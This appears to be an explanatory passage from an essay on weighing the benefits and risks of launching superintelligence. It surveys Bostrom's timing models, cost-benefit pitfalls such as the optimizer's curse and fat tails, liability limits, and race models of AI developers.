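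Discounting can also be a reason to hurry, because if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person loses more by postponing it. Bostrom also considered that people may value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Using a typical estimate from health economics, he found that this lengthens the best delay only moderately. With a 20% initial risk, 10% safety progress, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good afterwards, society should wait about a year instead of launching at once.

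Bostrom argues that safety research will move fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away. Risk falls by 5% a year until then, at an annual rate of 70% for the next few months, and by 25% over the following year. The best pause before full use is about nine months if the risk would be 20% today, and five years if it would be 95%. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then pause before using it widely.

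This advice depends on the burst of safety progress happening and on developers being able to stop at that point. Bostrom acknowledges that developers are less able to pause when rivals are close behind. He also adds a version in which safety tests influence the decision to launch, and notes that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

Old, sick and poor people would generally be better off with an earlier launch than young and comfortable people would, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour shorter delays. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could push development towards secretive or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the preface to the version he posted on a discussion forum,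 he advised readers not to focus too much on the specific numbers.

### What would happen without the AI

Jones's first model overstates how much is lost by switching the AI off, because it assumes that growth then stops completely. Houlden (2024) corrects this in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* by assuming that consumption still grows by 2% a year when the AI is off, so only growth beyond 2% counts as a benefit of the AI.

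A rough version of the correction replaces the 10% growth in Jones's logarithmic example with the 8% that AI adds. The ratio of growth to risk falls from 10 to 8, so the running time falls from 40 years to 20 and the accepted risk from 33% to 18%. Houlden's full model also counts the loss of a future in which people keep getting richer. In one case, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI was no longer worth using. The correction made less difference when the AI produced much faster growth, since 2% growth is then small by comparison.

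Houlden also examined a six-month pause that reduces the AI's annual risk by 5% or 10% of its initial level. The pause raised the total value of the future by as much as 3.27% in some cases and lowered it by around 0.4% in others. It helped only when the benefits of wealth diminished slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk by 10%. When the benefits diminish quickly, society runs the AI only briefly, so a pause removes less risk.

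Longer lives might also come from sources other than superintelligence. Bostrom considered the case where medicine cuts death rates to a level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy, just as superintelligence becomes possible but before anyone launches it. In his scenario with superintelligence five years away and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, because people who expect to live for centuries anyway lose less by waiting for a safer system. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence takes several decades to arrive.

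But Bostrom gives no probability for this breakthrough, so his main results don't show how much the prospect of better medicine should delay a launch. They also depend on superintelligence delivering the extra years. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of extending average remaining life to 1,400 years, and otherwise left it at 40, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years. The break-even risk would then fall from 97% to 77%, which is still very high because the assumed gain is so large. A reader who doubts the 1,400-year figure can learn more from the 33% threshold for a 20-year gain.

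### Caring whether humanity survives

Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who might live in the future, although they would lose their whole lives if humanity became extinct. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, finds this especially troubling because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of future lives at stake. Bostrom says he is only exploring one perspective, but Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless policies his paper encourages.

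In a reply to another critic on the forum, Bostrom wrote that he considers the person-affecting view one plausible part of a more complex morality, but does not claim it is correct or endorse it overall. He thinks philosophers can make progress by working out what each part implies. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it limits what anyone can infer from the result, because giving future people some moral weight could make an otherwise acceptable risk unacceptable.

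Giving more weight to future people usually lowers the acceptable risk, but not in every model. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the version with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with *γ* at 2. It would fall to zero if the future counted fully, because a one-time boost in wealth cannot compensate for losing an endless future. But when the AI also halved mortality, lowering the discount rate raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

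Jones held the birth rate constant in that example, so lower mortality also made the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justified a risk of up to 50%. Both results assume that people would never achieve the same reduction in mortality without the AI, which is a strong assumption over centuries. If a later generation could halve mortality safely, rushing would bring the benefit forward but put all of the future at risk. In 2003, Bostrom himself concluded for this reason that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

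People alive today may also care about humanity's survival, regardless of how long they themselves live. A critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, but that people also have ageing parents, which is a reason to move faster. He agreed that accounting for a wish for humanity to survive would require the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

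Even a modest wish to protect humanity's survival changes the launch date considerably. Suppose people would give up a tenth of the life expectancy they could get from the best launch date to make humanity's survival more likely. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, but 39% of the people alive today would die before the launch instead of 21%.

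Häggström doubts that many people would accept anything like Bostrom's thresholds. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey finding. But the case for accepting a large risk rests on people's own interests, so what they want is relevant to it.

He also argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far. Bostrom replied to the forum critic that analysing a patient's options can inform the patient's choice without making it for them. That answers the charge that his calculation ignores the patient's right to decide, but a launch would also impose the risk on people who had refused it.

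Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. The comparison is not exact, because a tiny chance would have failed Bostrom's test. Someone with 40 years left and 1,400 to gain would need at least a 3% chance of success. But generations that overestimated their chances would still have gambled, and each would have risked the existence of all later generations.

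Jones acknowledges a related weakness in his models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people consider extinction worse, since if only 10% of people died, the survivors could rebuild and have children. Jones notes that taking this view seriously could lead to lower cutoffs than his.

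### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money on making AI safer instead of accepting the risk. Jones estimated in 2025 how much this would be worth to Americans who care only about their own lives. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger arrives within 10 to 20 years, people could spread the cost over that time by spending 5–10% of GDP a year, provided the spending worked.

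How well safety spending would work is very uncertain. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, and safety work could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the value of a life to $5 million reduces the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP, while counting as many future people as there are people alive now raises it to 29.5%.

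Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was almost always zero, typically because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For instance, if the initial risk in the main example were 0.1% instead of 1%, no safety spending would be worthwhile.

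Jones compares these figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount. The value of a statistical life is less reliable for large risks than for small ones. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death cannot pay $10 million to avoid certain death, so the amount people would pay per unit of risk must eventually fall as the risk grows.

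Safety spending also affects the comparison with faster growth. In Jones's second model, 10% growth justifies a 1% extinction risk even when *γ* is 3. But if spending a few per cent of GDP would remove a third of that risk, building the same AI with more safety work is a better option. A developer who cites only the 1.9% cutoff leaves out that option.

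## What can a comparison of expected benefits and harms get wrong?

Jones and Bostrom chose figures for growth, lifespan and extinction risk, and worked out what would follow if those figures were right. A regulator has to estimate the figures first, often from little evidence, and then decide on behalf of people who may disagree. The comparison can go wrong even without wishful thinking. Some philosophers also hold that adding up benefits and harms is the wrong way to decide whether to put other people in danger.

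### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Suppose a government is choosing among ten research projects that would each deliver benefits worth 100. Analysts estimate these benefits with errors that average zero and follow a bell curve, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will still average about 131, because the top-ranked project is usually one that the analysts happened to overrate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it grows with the number of options. With two projects the higher estimate would average 111, and with three the highest would average 117.

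The overestimate can lead the government to approve a project it should reject. If each project also carried an expected harm of 120, the government should reject all ten. Each project has a 16% chance of a benefit estimate above 120, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will have one. The same error affects estimates of danger. If engineers compare ten equally risky reactor designs and pick the one with the lowest estimated accident rate, that estimate will usually be too low.

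*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the choice itself need not be bad. Someone who has to pick one of the ten projects loses nothing by picking the top one, and the only mistake is to expect 131 from it. The curse is weaker when one project is much better than the rest, since analysts will then usually choose it for its actual merits. It is also weaker when the estimates share their errors. A mistaken growth forecast used for all ten projects would not affect which one ranks first, though it could still make every estimate too high.

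Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what analysts would have expected before making it. Suppose the true values of similar projects average 100 and typically differ from that average by 20, and the estimates also typically err by 20. The new estimate and the average then deserve equal weight, so analysts should lower an estimate of 131 to about 115. If the estimates typically err by 40, they should lower it to about 106. Speculative projects need the largest corrections because their estimates tend to err the most.

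This correction works well for dams or drug trials, which have a track record. But Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the prior expectations should come from, and there may be no good answer for a technology with no close precedent. An enthusiast and a sceptic could start from different expectations, apply the same correction and still disagree.

### When the risk analysis is wrong

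A safety report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's reasoning has a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk of catastrophe from flawed reasoning is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of the danger comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

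A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

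Physicists also missed a flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An analysis central to the collider's safety report put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, reasoning that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature without destroying planets or stars. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis had not allowed for the fact that only survivors can look back at such a record. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The experts had relied on the report without knowing that correcting the flaw would still leave the estimated risk very low.

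A flaw in a risk estimate is often just as likely to mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but a risk estimated at one in a billion could rise by far more than it could fall. Allowing for possible flaws hardly changes the estimates of larger risks. Ord and colleagues say that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It therefore matters more for laboratories and reactors with tiny official accident rates than for AI, where many forecasters already put the risk at several per cent.

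Another objection is that, since no argument is certain, this reasoning would rule out even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to. They also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the overall estimate would be about one in ten million.

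A second, independent argument can remove much of the extra risk. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is one in 1,000, the total risk falls back to about two in a billion.

A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used this approach. It argued that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate, and that if they didn't, natural collisions would have produced them inside very dense stars, which would then not have lasted as long as they have. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the study's two authors later spoke of a probability below one in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, even if the collider is safe.

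Ord and colleagues warn that people who build a risk model with a desired result in mind tend to reach it, whether they are advocates hoping for safety or protesters expecting danger. Adding a second team is not enough if both teams want the same answer. Ord and colleagues recommend pairing a team that assesses the risk with one that tries to show that the project is dangerous.

### Adopting a technology before its harms are known

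A choice between launching a technology and rejecting it leaves out the option of starting small and watching what happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model that includes this option. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If so, the harm appears at an unpredictable time, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

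In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful in this way, and the harm would take 20 years to appear on average. Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. By the usual rules of probability, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once its extra output this year exceeds its expected loss, which is:

chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × total future loss if stuck

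Sectors where the technology could do the least damage should switch first, and others should follow as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that the damage in an affected sector could be one to five times its output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. The best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

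So a technology with greater promise should take longer to spread fully, the opposite of what Starr's cube law would imply. This is partly because the model makes damage proportional to the technology's power, so faster improvement also means worse disasters. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay now makes little difference. The first sectors should still adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18 by the model's formula. When the possible damage is small compared with output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

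The long delays depend partly on convenient assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users would gain almost nothing. They also assume that it improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, and that society learns about the danger just by letting time pass. They describe their work as a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

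In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover a technology's harms only by using it, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice. Suppose that there are two periods, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each, and that a harmful technology also does damage of 4 in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance that the technology is harmful is below 25%. But if full use in the first period reveals any harm, and society can then stop, the value of that information makes adoption worthwhile up to a 40% chance (ignoring discounting).

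Society should be more cautious if it can't reverse adoption. With the same figures and a 20% chance of harm, it should then adopt at only about two-thirds of full scale, rather than fully at once. Gans was considering harms such as misinformation and job losses, which people could notice and respond to. Learning by doing doesn't help with extinction, and waiting also does harm, as Bostrom's figures showed.

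### Disasters whose probability nobody knows

Cost-benefit analysis has been central to US rulemaking since 1981. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes a major limitation of the usual techniques, which require probabilities that analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Weitzman argued that ignorance about the most extreme outcomes can dominate the calculation.

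As a simplified example, suppose a disaster has a one-in-two chance of causing a loss of 1, a one-in-four chance of a loss of 3, a one-in-eight chance of a loss of 9, and so on. Each level is half as likely as the one before but three times as bad, so it adds more to the expected loss than the previous level does. An analyst who counts only the first five levels gets an expected loss of 6.6, but counting ten gives 57, and the total grows without limit as more levels are included.

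According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem," expected harm can be infinite when the possible damage has no known upper limit. Analysts can learn a lot from past data about ordinary outcomes but very little about extreme ones. An analyst who doesn't know how widely outcomes can vary must therefore assign extreme outcomes a higher probability than a bell curve would. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Expected harm is then infinite because the probability of worse outcomes falls more slowly than their harm grows.

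To get a finite answer, an analyst has to set a limit on how bad things can get, and the result depends on that limit. Weitzman set it through the value people place on avoiding the catastrophe. He noted that economists value a human life at roughly 100 times yearly consumption, but thought that civilisation might be worth far more than the lives of the people in it. At 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. At 100 times, the same formula gives 33%. Neither figure would work as a budget, and they differ only because of the value assigned to avoiding the catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure.

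Weitzman called his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", but he asked whether taking it too literally would freeze all progress, and admitted that he did not know the full answer. He suggested judging each danger separately. For example, astronomers know enough about asteroids to put a very low probability on a large impact, but nobody has seen how the climate responds to such a rapid release of greenhouse gases. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the theorem's technical details.

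Others doubt that the dismal theorem applies widely. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that it holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. *Testing the dismal theorem* looked for fat tails in estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem, but the third supported it at low discount rates. A wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support. These tests cover only what modellers have included, so they are weaker evidence about disasters that the models leave out.

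If nobody can estimate the probabilities, officials might use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a disease will kill 1,000 people, and a new treatment would save them all but has some chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million. The treatment lowers the expected number of deaths if the chance of an epidemic is below one in 1,000, but officials can't apply that test if they don't know whether the chance is one in 100 or one in a million. Under maximin, they would refuse the treatment. However, they would also refuse it if the disease were going to kill 900,000 people, no matter how unlikely the epidemic was.

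The maximin rule tells regulators to eliminate the worst possible outcome. In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) considers it a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend eliminating those cases. The rule makes more of a difference under Knightian uncertainty, when regulators cannot assign any probabilities to outcomes. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* suggests that AI may raise such problems, and warns that eliminating the worst case could impose serious costs, create new risks or rule out "miracles".

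Precaution can also cause harm. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. One of its examples is arsenic in American drinking water, which in the worst case might have killed more than 100 people a year. A strict limit would reduce that danger but raise water bills, and households that cut back on food or medicine to pay them could suffer too. This is a strong objection to considering the worst case of only one option. It is weaker when only one option risks extinction, because the worst cases are then far from equal.

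A related worry is that anyone could block a project by imagining a large enough disaster, however unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. If those probabilities are credible, regulators don't need a special rule for worst cases, because ordinary expected value gives them a reason to act.

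### Imposing risk on people who do not gain

Cost-benefit analysis usually adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose a chemical plant would bring $300 to each of 1,000 customers and do $2,000 of expected harm to each of its 100 neighbours. The customers gain $300,000 and the neighbours lose $200,000, so the plant passes the test. The customers could pay each neighbour $2,500 and still keep $50,000 of their gains, but the test does not require them to pay anything. The test also measures harm by what people would pay to avoid it, and poor neighbours can afford to pay less than rich ones.

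*A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Shrader-Frechette, 2005) discusses several philosophers who object to more than the unfair division. Alan Gewirth held that people have a right not to be caused to get cancer, and that nobody may trade this right away for benefits to others. On his view, the chemical plant would be no easier to justify if its benefits were twice as large. Alasdair MacIntyre and Douglas MacLean argued that some things have no price.

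The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that everyone has a more flexible right not to be endangered by others, which can be overridden if the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic might qualify, because drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to drive. An industrial plant that endangers its neighbours would not qualify if they get nothing in return.

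Shrader-Frechette accepts that analysts often use the method badly, but she blames the analysts, not the method. She criticises Starr and other practitioners for presenting their own value judgments as objective. She argues that a government has to combine the interests of millions of people somehow, and that critics who appeal to wisdom or intuition do not say whose intuitions should prevail when people disagree. She also argues that analysts can build fairness into the calculation. If they counted the neighbours' losses double, the chemical plant's costs would exceed its benefits by $100,000. Analysts who think that future generations have equal rights can set the discount rate to zero. She recommends that groups with different values produce rival analyses, which would expose assumptions that a single official study might hide.

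However, she goes too far in suggesting that the method can accommodate any right. She proposes, among other things, assigning a value of minus infinity to an outcome that violates a right. But multiplying minus infinity by even a one-in-a-billion chance still gives minus infinity. Almost every policy has some chance of causing someone's cancer, so almost all policies would come out equally bad. To avoid this, someone has to decide, outside the calculation, how much risk a person may impose on another before it violates a right. Weights also can't replace consent, because two neighbours may face the same danger and receive the same payment even though one agreed to the deal and the other refused it.

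Consent is harder to get for catastrophic risks than for the risks of a chemical plant. The people in danger may include most of the world, and after a large enough disaster nobody could compensate them. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, as Häggström accepted, so some form of collective decision has to replace individual consent. Philosophers who reject simply adding up benefits and harms still have to say what would make that decision fair.

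### Better arithmetic or a different test

A regulator who knew the true value and probability of every outcome would avoid most of these problems, with no risk of overrating the winning project, no reliance on a faulty safety report and no need to wait for more evidence. Without that knowledge, the regulator can still improve the calculation by marking down the most promising estimates, adding the chance of a flawed analysis and including gradual adoption among the options. Fat tails are harder, because a better calculation may show only that the answer depends on a guess about the worst case. The regulator can then publish results for several guesses or use a rule such as maximin, which ignores probabilities.

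Gewirth's and Hansson's objections would remain even if a regulator knew exactly how many people a plant would kill and how much everyone else would gain. The regulator would still need to ask whether anyone had the right to make that trade for the people who would be killed.

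## Why might developers and researchers accept more risk than the public would?

Most dangerous projects begin when a company or research team decides that a risk is worth taking, often before any regulator has compared the benefits and harms. Even honest, well-informed developers and researchers can accept more danger than the public would, because they would gain more from success and bear only part of the harm from failure.

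### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a project would earn a company $100 million but has a 10% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so society would lose $100 million on average. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss would be $20 million, leaving it $80 million ahead on average. The company would profit on average at any accident risk below 50%, even though society should refuse the project at any risk above 5%.

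The conflict disappears if the company also receives only a tenth of the benefit. A vaccine maker might earn $100 million from a vaccine worth $1 billion to society. If it bore a tenth of any damage, it would tolerate as much risk as society should. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would be too cautious. Companies take too much risk when their share of the benefit is larger than their share of the harm.

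The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Academic researchers can face a similar imbalance. A scientist who runs a dangerous experiment may gain a publication and a promotion, while everyone who lives near the laboratory shares the risk of an accident.

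### When a company cannot pay

Courts can correct the imbalance by making companies pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why this fails when the damage exceeds what a company owns. Someone with $30,000 loses no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a reactor that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only $100 million.

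The same limit discourages precautions. Suppose an accident at the reactor would do $1 billion of damage, and better valves costing $1.5 million would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The valves are worth buying because they prevent $10 million of expected damage. But if the utility is liable for every accident and can lose at most $100 million, they save it only 1% of that, or $1 million, so it won't buy them.

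Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes companies liable only if they failed to take proper care. Buying the valves would then free the utility from all liability, saving it 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, so it would buy them. A utility with only $50 million would still refuse.

Compulsory insurance, which American reactor operators must carry under the Price-Anderson Act, can make a company pay for expected damage through its premiums. But if the insurer cannot check the company's precautions, the company may take even fewer than it would without insurance.

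Lack of money is probably not the main problem with the largest AI developers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that many startups might go bankrupt. The largest startups have become much richer since then. Trout doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and thought competition distorted their decisions more. He still recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, which could benefit his employer, an AI insurance company.

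Liability cannot deter anyone from causing human extinction, because no court would be left to award damages. Developers' own wish to stay alive might deter them instead.

### A danger that developers share

Developers who would die in a catastrophe have a reason to be careful, but they may expect to gain more than other people from taking the risk. Like the heart patient, they would then accept a higher chance of death.

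The risk of dying in a catastrophe deters a founder even less when rivals would create most of that risk anyway. Suppose other companies will create a 10% risk regardless, and a new company would raise it to 11%. The founder values her survival at 100 and owning the company at another 5, provided that she survives. Staying out is worth 0.90 × 100, or 90, and entering is worth 0.89 × 105, or 93.45, so she enters. If she had no rivals and her company would create the whole 11% risk, entering would still be worth 93.45, but staying out would be worth 100, so she would stay out.

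Suppose eleven founders make this calculation one after another, each adding one percentage point of risk. Each founder gains by entering, but they end up with 93.45 each, compared with 100 if nobody had started. Other people face the same 11% risk without owning a company.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that rivals will carry on regardless, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the example, the founder should stay out if her entry would make rivals speed up enough to push the total risk above about 14%. The assumption that rivals won't react needs evidence, because it is convenient for anyone who wants to enter.

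### Racing to be first

Developers may want more caution than competition allows. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build the first powerful AI could lead every team to neglect safety anyway.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. They call *e* enmity, which is how much more a team values its own success than a rival's.

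Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the prize is worth having only if the AI works. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

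*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Larger prizes reduce safety, and so do extra teams, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by taking a risk. Safety rises with *μ*, since cutting corners helps less when skill decides the race. With *μ* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Prize and information | Two teams | Five teams |
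|---|---:|---:|
| Full enmity, nobody knows any team's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Half enmity, nobody knows any team's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Full enmity, everyone knows every team's skill | 67% | 83% |

Knowledge makes this race more dangerous because the leading team can see how close its nearest rival is. At full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. With two teams, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages two thirds. But extra teams do not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than skimping on safety, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

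*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) disagrees with earlier work about the effect of information, concluding that races are less risky when states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when small leads decide the race. States that discover they are far apart may compete less, while states that discover they are close may drastically cut safety.

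Real people also seem to respond to how close the race is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended mainly on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the race. Being behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about company executives, but it suggests that a company's safety standards may change when a rival overtakes it.

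Teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so they can't reward a rival for being careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader will pause out of self-interest without a government forcing it to.

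This is the best theoretical reason to expect restraint, but it depends on firms judging the danger correctly. If their hopes for the technology lead them to underestimate a high risk, they may race when an accurate estimate would have made them stop. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder, because a firm that secretly breaks a truce can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency therefore helps in this model, whereas it increased the danger in Armstrong's model, where rivals could not respond to one another.

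A single company may achieve little by restraining itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power the companies devote to research would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one company adopted the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly. If all three kept racing but spent a quarter of their computing power on safety, instead of 5%, the risk would still be 54%.

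Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, and then set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to race that fast. His results therefore don't show that real companies face such a risk. The benefit of delay also depends on his assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing.

In practice, several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that these work in the long term. In September 2026, leaders of four American AI companies also endorsed slowing down.

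Fear for an industry's reputation can produce more lasting restraint. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Trout recounts, American reactor owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They created an institute that inspects plants and grades their operators, and their joint insurer covers only the institute's members. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the owners created the institute only after an accident, and the government could still revoke a licence if pressure from other owners failed. Without such policing, a shared reputation gives each company only a weak reason to be careful. If an accident would cost ten equal companies a total of $10 billion in lost business, the one that caused it might lose only $1 billion.

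### One mistake among ten careful groups

Even people with no selfish motive can take too much risk as a group. Suppose that ten research groups could each carry out a harmful project, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 60%, so there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. In general, with *N* groups and an error rate of *p*, the chance is:

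1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

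The formula assumes that groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same study, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one went ahead could be as low as 5%. The effect also works in reverse when any group can block a project. If a good project needs approval from ten bodies that each have a 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, at least one will block it about 40% of the time.

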